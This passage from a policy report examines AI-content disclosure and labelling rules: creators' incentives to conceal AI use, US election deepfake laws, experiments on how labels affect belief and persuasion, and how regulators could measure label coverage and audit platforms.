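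The next table shows what happens if creators' values of f are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Chance of detection | Penalty | Avoid AI | Conceal it | Disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| 60% | $3 | 66% | 7% | 27% |
| 60% | Above $6 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| 80% | None | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| 20% | None | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| 20% | $60 | 13% | 68% | 19% |
| 20% | Above $106 | 70% | 0% | 30% |

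When the chance of detection is 60%, only creators whose audiences moderately dislike AI conceal their use of it. Creators whose audiences hardly mind AI have little reason to hide it, and those whose audiences hate it would suffer too much harm if caught. When the chance of detection is 20% and there is no penalty, only creators whose audiences barely care disclose their use of AI, so the label mainly reaches the viewers who have the least need for it.

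Wu and colleagues assume that detection works more than half the time, so the 20% rows fall outside their model. Those rows may be more realistic for text, because ordinary editing can keep a detector from finding a watermark.

Stopping concealment also has a drawback, because in this example it leaves 70% of creators working by hand when AI would produce equally good posts for $30 less. Wu and colleagues find that mandatory disclosure makes creators as a group worse off. They also find that as AI improves, the platform does best by first setting penalties high enough to prevent concealment, then tolerating some concealment, and finally dropping the penalty.

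That last result is a poor guide for legislators because the platform in the model aims only to maximize its own revenue. A government that wants to prevent fraud or election deception has reasons to keep a penalty that such a platform would drop. The model also assumes that creators whom the platform wrongly flags can clear themselves without effort or expense, unlike the Chinese artists who livestream their drawing to prove they did it themselves.

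### Political advertising in the United States

By late 2025, 28 US states had laws on AI-generated or manipulated media in election campaigns, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Most require a disclaimer, but Texas and Minnesota instead ban certain deepfakes in the period before an election. The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write new rules on AI in campaign advertising.

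States differ in what triggers the duty and what the disclaimer must include. Florida's 2024 law covers political advertisements that use AI to show a real person doing something that never happened, if the aim is to harm a candidate or mislead voters about a ballot measure. The disclaimer must state that the advertisement was made wholly or partly with generative AI, and omitting it can be a crime. Michigan's disclaimer goes beyond how the advertisement was made and warns viewers that the material has been manipulated and shows speech or conduct that did not occur.

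In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down two California laws passed in 2024. One required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Mendez found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The other required a label on parody and allowed lawsuits against people who distributed deceptive election content. Mendez ruled that it violated the First Amendment.

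Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign video using an imitation of her voice, was among those who challenged the laws. The label requirement came close to banning his video because, as Mendez had noted in an earlier order, a label of the required size would have filled the whole screen.

The rulings left in place a third California law, which requires political committees to disclose AI in their own advertisements. Such laws have a better chance in court because they resemble the notices that identify who paid for an advertisement, which the US Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United* in 2010. But a law that covers only committees does not apply to ordinary people who post fakes, and neither do the EU's rules, which exempt personal use.

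### Whom the disclaimer hurts

In 2024, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University tested disclaimers based on the Florida and Michigan laws, using advertisements for fictional candidates. Viewers who saw a disclaimer thought less of the candidate who made the advertisement. In attack advertisements, the disclaimer hurt the attacker and not the candidate under attack.

If a disclaimer loses the attacker votes, campaigns have a reason not to make deepfakes of their rivals, and the law could prevent deception even if few viewers read the disclaimer. But campaigns also have a reason to leave the disclaimer out. And because viewers react to the mention of AI, a candidate who used it for something harmless, such as a background, might lose support too. Such effects are also easier to detect with fictional candidates, because viewers have no existing loyalties to them.

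### Compliance around elections

Some campaigns do disclose AI. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, posted a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate. The fake Schumer spoke words the real one had said to a reporter, and a small note in the corner labeled the video as AI-generated. Many viewers could miss a note like that, and those who noticed it would not learn from it that the quotation was real and only the footage was fake.

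Single cases don't show how many advertisers comply. Google has required political advertisers to declare realistic AI content since late 2023, and Meta since early 2024. Their records show how many advertisers declared AI but, like China's removal totals, don't show how many should have done so.

The clearest figures from the 2024 election concern platforms. Frances-Wright and Meyer (2024), in *Platforms fail to label and remove AI-generated and manipulated election content*, searched Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for copies of 12 fakes that journalists had already exposed. They found 154 posts that the platforms had neither removed nor properly labelled. These posts had at least 51 million views, excluding those on Facebook and Instagram, which did not provide view counts. Unlabelled copies of one fake, which imitated Joe Biden's voice swearing after he withdrew from the race,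 had more than 28 million views on X alone.

State advertising laws would not have covered many of these posts. For example, an AI-generated picture of a crowd at a Harris rally came from an X account that was labeled as parody in its profile but not in the post. Other people then shared the picture with the false claim that the Harris campaign had published it. The campaign could not have prevented this by following disclosure rules, because it hadn't made the picture.

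### When the rule mainly burdens the honest

A disclosure rule mainly burdens honest people when a label harms whoever uses it and concealment rarely has consequences. The burden is hardest to justify if the same label also covers harmless uses. Scientific writing comes close to meeting these conditions. A researcher who had AI correct the grammar may have to make the same kind of statement as one who had it write the results section, while a researcher who stays silent is unlikely to be caught. He and Bu report that the Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions asks for no disclosure because its editors can't screen consistently for AI.

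Disclosure rules also burden some authors more than others. At the cancer journals, authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that authors who disclose AI translation may reveal to reviewers that English isn't their first language, which could expose them to prejudice. They suggest hiding such statements from reviewers until the review is over, which would reduce this risk without weakening the rule.

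Defenders of disclosure rules can reply that a widely broken rule still gives an institution grounds to act when it finds a violation. The machine learning conference ICML did this with a different kind of AI rule. It rejected 497 papers connected with 398 reviewers who had broken restrictions on AI that they had explicitly accepted, according to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). Without that agreement, the reviewers could have argued that nobody had told them not to use AI. A duty to disclose works similarly, because an editor who discovers AI-written text needs to prove only that the author hid it, not that the text is bad.

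Disclosure can also protect authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that an author who honestly states their AI use at submission has evidence of what they used it for if someone later cites a detector to accuse them of using it for more than they disclosed.

The evidence that rules create a norm is weaker. Disclosure in journals has increased since 2023, but about two-thirds of the disclosing papers that He and Bu found were in journals with an AI policy. That is close to the 70% of journals that have one, so there is no clear sign that a policy by itself makes authors more likely to disclose. When the cancer journals banned AI in peer review, the number of AI-written reviews fell in the first quarter of the ban but then started rising again. Elsevier's separate declaration and ICLR's threat of rejection are more encouraging, although neither proves that the rule caused the higher disclosure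 rate.

A disclosure rule works better for deepfakes of political rivals than for prose polished with AI. A candidate shown in a fake speech knows they never gave it and has every reason to complain, so the fake is likely to be detected even without software. Campaign committees also have names, bank accounts and records that a regulator can inspect. The rule works much less well for an invented crowd or a fake witness, because no real person can say that the picture is false. An anonymous account can post either kind of fake with little fear of a penalty.

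## How people react to AI labels

The effect of an accurate label depends on whether viewers notice it, what they think it means and what they do about it. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly choose who sees a label and then compare people's answers. In most of these experiments, labels make people somewhat less likely to believe a fake image. They do little to make AI-written arguments less persuasive, and they undo only part of the damage a deepfake does to the person in it.

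### Belief

The main evidence on images comes from *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already exposed as misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels in a small banner under the image. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, then, after an unrelated task, rated how much they believed its claim.

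On average, the labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers. A plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw that label believed the claim about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of those who saw no label. Most people who would have believed the fake without a label probably still believed it with one.

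In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found a larger reduction of 0.27 standard deviations among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Participants saw twelve Instagram-style posts, half with AI images and half with genuine news photographs, and judged whether each event had happened. Labels may be more useful to people trying to tell real pictures from fake ones, but the two studies also differed in country and date.

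Not every experiment finds that labels affect whether people believe the content. *It Works When It Works* reports that labels on political images made people less likely to think a human had created the images, but did not change how true people thought they were. Labels with these effects serve people's right to know but do not reduce deception.

Among studies of AI labels on text, the best sample comes from Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. They surveyed 3,861 British adults in mid-2024 from a panel that recruits people at randomly chosen addresses, which represents the public better than the survey-website volunteers most researchers use. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, it ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated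 the article.

The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also made readers less interested in learning more about the policy, but had no detectable effect on their support for it or their general concern about misinformation. The text was the same with and without the label, so the lower accuracy ratings don't show that readers had become better at spotting errors.

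### Persuasion

An article can change readers' opinions even if they doubt its author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024 and reported the results in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote messages in favour of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each participant rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message about it and rated their support again. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

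The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made almost no difference. Support was 0.11 points higher with the AI label than with no label, with a margin of error from 1.73 points lower to 1.96 points higher. Even at the low end of that range, the label would have removed only about 18% of the persuasive effect. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so inattention can't explain the result. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate participants thought the message was or on whether they would share it.

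The AI label might have had a larger effect if it hadn't described the model as an "expert". That word could have offset some distrust of AI, and might explain why perceived accuracy fell in the British study but not in this one. The study also used policies on which few people had firm views. But Wang and colleagues used a plain label and a much better-known proposal, and didn't find a change in support either.

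Labels probably matter more for images than for text. A photograph of a collapsed bridge is evidence only if a camera took it, so learning that AI made it removes the reason to believe it. Learning that AI wrote an argument for paying student athletes does not change how strong the argument is. Gallegos and colleagues make a similar point about their own messages, which relied on facts and logic. They expect that labels could reduce persuasion more when AI text imitates a personal, human voice. On current evidence, though, labelling AI-written political messages would inform voters but not protect them from being persuaded.

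### Judgements of people in deepfakes

The AI Act requires labels on deepfakes partly because deepfakes can ruin the reputation of the person they show. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, on whether a warning prevents this damage.

In the first two experiments, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting to taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

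In the second experiment, the average rating was −0.29 in the control group, 2.14 among people who watched the deepfake without a warning, and 0.62 among those who had read the specific warning. The share of the video's effect that survived the warning is therefore

(0.62 − (−0.29)) / (2.14 − (−0.29)) = 0.91 / 2.43 ≈ 37%.

This figure is imprecise because only 34 people were in the group with the specific warning. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a range of about 10% to 65%.

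Of the participants who were warned about the deepfake and agreed that it was fake, 45% still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. Others may have thought the warning was wrong, but that doesn't explain the whole effect.

The second experiment also included a real video of an actor making the same confession, and a general warning that deepfakes exist. The table shows how many participants judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason. In the control group, 10% did.

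| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

The bottom row shows that if a platform wrongly flags a genuine recording as a deepfake, the person in it may escape some of the blame they deserve. The general warning made people less willing to judge Carter guilty without making them more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings, which may make people distrust all videos.

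The third experiment used a video generated entirely with AI, in which a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The results were similar. Of the participants who received no warning, 87.5% believed the accusation because of the deepfake, compared with 56% of those who had read a specific warning.

The main weakness of these experiments is that Carter and the influencer are fictional. Participants had to imagine that each was a real person and that the video of them was fake within the story. Some may have lost track of this, or assumed that a story about a confession was meant to have a guilty character. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of such confusion in participants' written explanations but accept they can't rule it out. Viewers also know something about most real politicians, which could make a false confession easier to dismiss.

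Spearing, Norgard and colleagues published a follow-up in August 2026, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which used larger samples but still a fictional scenario. It reports two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. In a deepfake podcast clip, a witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning again reduced the video's influence without eliminating it. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. Even with both the warning and this information, the video kept about half of the influence it had with no warning and the witness presented as a respected doctor.

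Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in a story. The warning gave them a reason to discard the accusation but no other suspect, so some kept the only explanation they had. If that is right, a correction that also explains what happened should work better than a label, but someone has to find out what happened first.

### When people treat the label as a verdict

These deepfake studies and the American image experiments can't fully show whether labels improve discernment, the ability to tell true content from false. Measuring that requires both true and false claims, and both ordinary photographs and AI images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) included all of these in a survey of 1,354 people from the United States and the EU. Each participant judged 24 posts. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some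 saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

| Type of post | How belief in the claim changed when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | Fell |
| AI image, true claim | Fell |
| Ordinary photograph, false claim | Rose |
| Ordinary photograph, true claim | No clear change |

Legislators want only the first change, and it was small. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with a labeled AI image and 82.1% with an unlabeled one. The second and third changes are errors. Participants seem to have treated "AI-generated" as a sign that the claim was false, and the absence of a label as a sign that it was true.

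The researchers measured discernment with a standard score from psychology:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The labels made people very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The score for this ability is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a person believes, F is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Someone who believes 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones would score 0.48, while someone who believes 40% and 25% would score 0.42.

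The result depends on the mix of posts. Each type made up a quarter of the total, but a real feed may have far more false claims with AI images than true ones, or far fewer. The true claims with AI images were also artificial. The researchers had found too few real examples, so they rewrote the captions of debunked posts to make them accurate. But other studies also find that people distrust accurate content with an AI label. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite work by Altay and Gilardi in which people found accurate headlines less credible when they carried the label, partly because they assumed AI had done all the work.

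About 76% of participants who saw the labels still wanted them on real platforms. In a 2025 Ipsos poll, 79% of respondents across 30 countries agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI, according to *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, a summary by the agency Sherlock Communications. If people have a right to know, this preference is a good reason to provide labels, regardless of how they affect discernment. It also means that people may expect more protection from labels than they can give.

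### The implied truth effect

The implied truth effect is the tendency to find unlabelled content more credible because other content carries a label. Pennycook and colleagues described it in a 2020 study of fact-checking labels on headlines. In their first experiment, which Pawelczyk and colleagues use as a comparison, the labels lowered belief in flagged headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in unflagged ones by 0.011.

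The German study tested for the same effect with AI labels. Each participant in the label groups saw six AI images, only three of which were labelled. On the same 0 to 1 scale, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the image that carried it by 0.091. Seeing labels raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

Incomplete labelling could therefore do more harm than good if coverage is low enough. If platforms label a share c of AI images, and unlabelled ones gain 0.019, the average change in belief in AI images is

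−0.091c + 0.019(1 − c).

The change in belief is zero when coverage (c) is about 17%. In the Maastricht study, platforms had labelled 33% of deepfakes from risk-related searches. At that level of coverage, belief falls by 0.017, about a fifth of the reduction at full coverage. The calculation assumes that the implied truth effect is the same at every level of coverage, but the effect could grow as coverage improves, because people would have more reason to trust that an unlabelled image is real.

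The implied truth effect isn't always harmful, because greater trust in genuine news photographs is an improvement. When Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed unlabelled photographs and AI images separately, belief rose by 0.024 for genuine photographs and by 0.011 for AI images, and only the increase for photographs was statistically significant. The study was too small to establish that the two kinds of image differ, and *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of an implied truth effect.

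A more serious problem is that AI labels can falsely reassure people about photographs without one, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues found. Labelling more AI images can't fix this, because a real picture of an old flood with a caption claiming that it happened yesterday will never need an AI label. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect when they labelled headlines, so it may be specific to images.

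One possible remedy is to label authentic content too. Pennycook and colleagues found that "verified" labels on true headlines removed the implied truth effect, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "human-made" label in the same way. But unlike "verified", "human-made" describes only the picture and doesn't mean that anyone has checked the claim, so the old flood photograph would qualify for it too.

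### Labels about origin and labels about harm

Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels that describe how an image was made, such as "AI-generated", with labels that warn it may deceive, such as "false" or "misleading". In their first experiment, "manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as "AI-generated". "False" lowered it by 0.23, but the difference from "AI-generated" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a label describing the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34.

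The kind of label mattered more for sharing. The "AI-generated" label reduced people's stated willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. The other three labels in the first experiment all reduced it noticeably. People may share a picture because it is funny or striking, and learning that AI made it doesn't necessarily make it less so. Labeling a picture false may also make sharing it embarrassing.

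The German study found no difference in belief between the two kinds of label. However, the text under its "misleading" label also stated that AI had generated the post, so both groups received the same information about the image's origin.

An "AI-generated" label is easier for regulators to mandate than a warning about harm, because nobody has to decide what is misleading, but it has less effect on sharing.

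Viewers don't keep information about how content was made separate from information about whether it is true. Wittenberg and colleagues asked participants what they had learned from each label. Labels that mentioned AI best explained how the image was made, as intended. But participants on average also said that every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, even labels that gave no information about its truth.

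### Wording and detail

A label's wording affects what people think it means. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Epstein and colleagues found that people correctly connect "AI-generated" with content made by AI, but take "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to deceive. The implied accusation may make "manipulated" reduce belief more than "AI-generated" does, and it would be unfair to an illustrator who used AI openly.

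Platforms have made the wording harder to follow by using several labels at once. Besides its "AI info" label, Instagram puts the notice "likely made with AI" in some post descriptions. Rijsbosch and colleagues also found an optional "AI creator" label that describes an account but can appear on its posts, so viewers can't tell from it whether AI made a particular picture.

Gong, Peng and Cui (2026) concluded that ambiguous labels may put people off engaging with content. China's rules require such labels for content that is only declared or suspected to be AI-generated. These labels reflect the uncertainty in the evidence, but they leave viewers to decide how to treat the content.

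*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) tested AI labels with three levels of detail on 105 participants. Participants found the more detailed labels more informative and trustworthy, and were just as willing to engage with the images. LeeYouk describes research on news in which readers said they preferred detailed disclosures, but the detailed versions made them less trusting and less willing to subscribe, as well as more likely to check sources.

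LeeYouk also built an experimental feed in which creators could show which parts of an image AI had changed, and why. In a test with 15 viewers, people used this information and became more aware of partial edits, but approving of a disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust the image. This is sensible, because a creator can disclose AI use and still be wrong about what happened.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms teach users that AI labels don't indicate misinformation. It is unknown whether this would prevent the side effects, and research on credibility warnings gives some reason for doubt. In that research, the implied truth effect persisted even after participants were told how the labelling policy worked, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026).

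### Engagement on real platforms

Field evidence is scarcer. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) examined how audiences responded to TikTok posts before and after the platform made creators disclose AI-generated content. The analysis covered about 1.1 million posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. In the 2026 version, the same researchers combined this analysis with eight preregistered experiments and concluded that disclosure reduces engagement.

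Their explanation is that viewers feel less connected to the creator. People can form one-sided bonds with influencers, and a disclosure weakens the bond partly because it suggests that the creator made less effort. Disclosures that signalled more effort had a smaller negative effect. Concerns about quality and a general dislike of AI did not explain the result. Wittenberg and colleagues, by contrast, found that an "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on people's willingness to like a post, which may be because their participants saw a single post and had no relationship with its creator.

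The TikTok data alone can't prove that the label caused the drop. Creators who disclose AI may differ from those who don't, and they may have changed their videos at about the same time. The experiments avoid this problem, but they measure reactions in an artificial setting. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) compared AI posts on TikTok with and without labels and found no statistically significant difference in engagement. That comparison is also observational, and viewers may have recognised some of the unlabelled posts as AI.

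The loss probably depends on the content. *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, Copenhagen Business School's summary of its study, warns that the loss may be greatest for content that relies on authenticity or emotional value. If so, a charity appeal would lose more than a diagram.

Lower engagement is weak evidence that labels slow the spread of harmful fakes. It may reduce the reach of posts whose creators disclosed AI use, most of which could be harmless, but it does not limit undisclosed AI fakes. It also disadvantages honest creators, much as people are trusted less when they disclose AI use at work.

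### Do people notice the labels?

In a laboratory study, Mitrevska and colleagues recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at faces labelled "Made with AI", labelled "Made by a human" or not labelled. Labels changed brain activity within about a third of a second, in a signal that researchers associate with detecting something unexpected. Participants also moved their eyes around labelled faces more often, in shorter glances, but did not look at them for longer overall. Brain responses to AI-generated and real faces did not differ, so participants had little in the picture itself to help them spot a wrong label.

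Those participants saw one face at a time and had little else to look at. A few participants in the American image experiments wrote that they had missed the banner at first, even though they had only one post to examine in the survey. Many people in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' European and American focus groups had never noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them.

A label's placement also matters, because people can't react to a label they don't see. When *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* came out in August 2025, Instagram's browser version showed no AI labels. On TikTok, some creators disclosed AI only in a hashtag or description, which the app often hid until viewers expanded the text.

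A full-screen warning that covers the picture until the viewer clicks would be almost impossible to miss. Wittenberg and colleagues mention this option but note its drawbacks. It would be hard to justify for every AI-generated cartoon and would interrupt people far more often than a banner.

### What happens when labels are everywhere

None of these experiments shows how people react after months of seeing labels. Most lasted about ten minutes, and the largest showed each person a single post. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the effect of labels shrinks with repetition, but they couldn't test this with their own design.

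The closest evidence comes from the British study. Before showing the article, Wang and colleagues gave half of the participants a short text explaining that AI can write convincingly and that publishers increasingly use it for news. They expected this to strengthen the label's effect, but it weakened the effect on perceived accuracy. People who have just learned that AI is common may find a label less alarming. If so, the distrust in these studies could fade as AI content becomes normal. This is weak evidence, though, because reading one short text is very different from using a labelled feed for a year.

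When most content carries a label, viewers may stop noticing it, as with any notice that appears too often, and then it no longer serves even the right to know. Or they may keep noticing it but learn that it is a poor guide to whether content is true. Suppose a feed contains 10 false AI posts and 10 harmless ones, all with labels. A viewer who treats the label as a warning is right half the time. If the feed instead has 490 harmless AI posts, the same viewer is right 2% of the time and has good reason to stop treating the label as a warning. The label would then do less harm to true content, but it would also offer less protection against fakes.

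### From a survey to a feed

People on social media usually spend a few seconds on a post, and nobody asks them afterwards whether they believed it. Asking that question in a survey prompts participants to think about accuracy, and they may use the label to answer it because the researchers have removed most other clues. For example, Höltervennhoff et al. and Pawelczyk et al. both blurred the account names, so participants couldn't consider who had posted the picture.

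What people say they would share may also differ from what they do share. Researchers can get closer to real behaviour with a mock feed, in which participants scroll, like and share while the software randomly adds labels to some posts. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes this method alongside experiments on live platforms, where people often don't know researchers are studying them and so behave naturally. But outside researchers on a live platform can use only the features open to ordinary users, so they can't make Instagram show its own AI label to a random half of viewers.

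Labels could have considerably smaller effects on social media than in the survey simply because fewer people notice them. In England, 26% of restaurant customers noticed calorie labels. If the same share of social media users noticed AI labels, and everyone in the survey had noticed them, the 0.14 reduction in belief would shrink to about 0.04. The side effects should shrink too, because someone who never notices labels has no reason to trust a picture more when it lacks one.

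## What regulators should measure

Most official figures on AI disclosure count activity, such as how many companies have signed a code, how many labels platforms have added or how many accounts a regulator has penalised. The EU's code had about 190 signatories in August 2026, according to Nemecek and colleagues, and 266 by mid-November. A regulator can't infer from that increase whether more deepfakes carried a label in November than in August, or whether viewers noticed the labels.

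Regulators can still count activity, such as inspections and answered complaints, to check whether enforcement has begun. If a national authority has done neither, any improvement in its country probably has another cause. But to find out whether a rule works, regulators have to measure results, and which results matter depends on the rule's goal.

*Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (Craswell, 2013) distinguishes static disclosures, which help people choose among products already on sale, from dynamic ones, which push sellers to offer better products. AI labels could do either. A regulator who studied only viewers would miss changes in what sellers do, such as a hotel replacing an AI-generated sea view with a real photograph to avoid the label.

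### A measure for each step

The table lists measures for the steps between a disclosure rule and its goals, and the simplest way to make each figure look better than it should.

| Measure | Source of data | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of deepfakes with a label, by level of risk | Random samples of posts that people code by hand | Label many harmless cartoons and publish one overall average |
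| False positives: share of human-made files with an AI label | Test uploads of new photographs and drawings | Count only successful appeals, and make appeals difficult |
| Survival: share of marked files whose mark is readable after upload | Files that testers upload, download and check | Recognise the test accounts and treat their files better |
| Noticing and understanding: share of viewers who recall the label and can explain it | Questions to people who have just scrolled through a feed | Count the labels displayed, or ask whether people like them |
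| Discernment | Randomised experiments with true and false posts | Test only false posts with AI images |
| Belief in unlabelled fakes | The same experiments, with a group that sees no labels | Leave out that group |
| Concealment: share of AI users who don't disclose | Marked files that uploaders did not declare, and anonymous surveys | Strip the marks before counting |
| Tracing: share of files that investigators link to the right generator | Blind tests with files of known origin | Use only fresh, unedited files |
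| Harm, such as fraud losses | Police, banks and complaints from victims | Classify fewer cases as involving AI |

Regulators should measure coverage separately for each level of risk because an average can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a platform labels 95% of 900 harmless AI posts and 20% of 100 deepfakes about a war. Its overall coverage is 87.5%. The Maastricht audit found a milder version of this gap. Across its whole sample, 58% of AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts had a platform label or a visible notice in the picture, but the share in risk-related searches ranged from 20% to 50%, depending on the platform.

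Regulators should measure coverage by views as well as by posts. If a platform labels nine deepfakes with 1,000 views each and misses one with 8 million, it has covered 90% of the posts but about 0.1% of the views. Platforms should also record when they add each label, because a label added after most people have seen the post does little good.

Concealed AI use is harder to measure. Platforms could count files uploaded with a readable AI mark but no declaration, but this would miss everyone who removes the mark first. Surveys can reach some of these people if the method protects respondents. For example, each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answers truthfully whether they have concealed AI use. About half will answer "yes" because of the coin. If 60% answer "yes", the extra 10 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% have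 concealed AI use.

Legislators care most about harm, but fraud losses alone are a poor measure of a labelling rule. Losses can rise because criminals have better tools, even if the rule prevents some fraud, and many victims never learn whether a voice on the phone was AI-generated. Regulators should therefore compare losses from types of fraud that labels could plausibly affect, such as fake advertisements on platforms, with losses from types they can't, such as private calls.

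### How many exposures a label reaches

A regulator can combine the measures to estimate how often a label reaches a viewer. Call one person seeing one deepfake an exposure. The Maastricht audit's 33% is the best available figure for coverage of deepfakes in risky contexts. Assume that 80% of labels are visible without a click, and that viewers notice half of the visible ones. The share of exposures in which the viewer notices a label is then

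0.33 × 0.80 × 0.50 ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

Only the 33% was measured. It is a share of posts, so applying it to exposures assumes that labelled and unlabelled deepfakes have similar audiences. The 80% is a reasonable assumption. In the audit, the share ranged from 60% on Instagram to 100% on TikTok and X. The 50% is a guess, because nobody has published the share of users who notice AI labels in their own feeds. In England, 26% of customers noticed calorie counts. If viewers noticed visible AI labels at the same rate, the result would fall to 7%.

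A regulator can also use the calculation to decide what to fix. Making every label visible without a click would raise the result from 13% to 16.5%, while doubling coverage to 66% would raise it to 26%.

### What the official data leave out

The EU's DSA requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions in "statements of reasons" and send them to a public database, but the database contains little about AI labels. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) found about 153 million statements tagged as synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026. About 130 million reported a removal, 19 million a demotion and 1.4 million a label.

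The database counts statements rather than separate posts, and the tag doesn't mean that a platform acted because the content was synthetic. These figures therefore don't show that platforms remove about 90 fakes for every one they label, and Sekwenz warns against such readings.

Instagram's entries suggest that most AI labels are never reported to the database. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 99.97% of Instagram's synthetic-media statements from January 2025 to September 2026 reported a removal or demotion. Yet 34% of the Instagram posts they collected, including those from searches for AI content, carried an AI label. One likely reason is that the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide to the database, lists "labelled content" among the visibility restrictions, and a platform may not consider a neutral AI notice a restriction.

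Platforms could report labels in a searchable form, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter for labelling decisions on the four platforms they studied, and only Instagram and X seemed to use the synthetic-media tag. The European Commission could close much of this gap by requiring platforms to report AI labels separately from restrictions, along with the number of posts they checked.

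The main gap in China's rules is that no binding standard defines how well platforms must detect AI content that is already circulating (Qian, *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*). The regulator's guidance on detection is vague and voluntary. If a platform misses 30% of AI videos, the rules don't make clear whether it has complied. The EU's code mentions error rates and false positives but doesn't set numerical limits either.

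Text watermarks have no shared test. Existing benchmarks differ in passage length, attacks and false-positive rates, so a detector could pass one and fail another. Nemecek and colleagues also cite evaluations across 11 languages in which both text quality and detection varied. A provider that reported only English results could hide poor performance in other languages.

A shared test of watermark detectors should include edited texts and require providers to state how much editing each result allows for. Delbianco and colleagues simulated a detector set to miss 10% of marked texts when the texts were unedited. Replacing 15% of the words raised the share it missed to between 80% and 99.8%. A provider could therefore publish an accurate 10% error rate for a detector that misses most marked texts after this much editing.

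### How large an audit has to be

The Maastricht audit's main result comes from only 43 deepfakes. For a random sample, the usual margin of error on a share p among n items is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With a sample of 43 and a measured rate of 33%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. If platforms improved from 33% to 43% the next year, regulators probably couldn't distinguish that improvement from chance with a second audit of the same size.

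To get the margin down to 5 points, an auditor needs

n = 1.96² × 0.33 × 0.67 / 0.05² ≈ 340 deepfakes.

About 11% of the posts from the risk-related searches were deepfakes, so finding 340 deepfakes would require checking about 3,100 posts. That sample would give one figure for all four platforms combined. A 5-point margin for each platform would require about 12,400 posts in total, assuming that coverage and the share of deepfakes were similar on each. Comparing two audits combines the uncertainty of both, so with 340 deepfakes in each, a change would have to exceed about 7 points to be distinguishable from chance.

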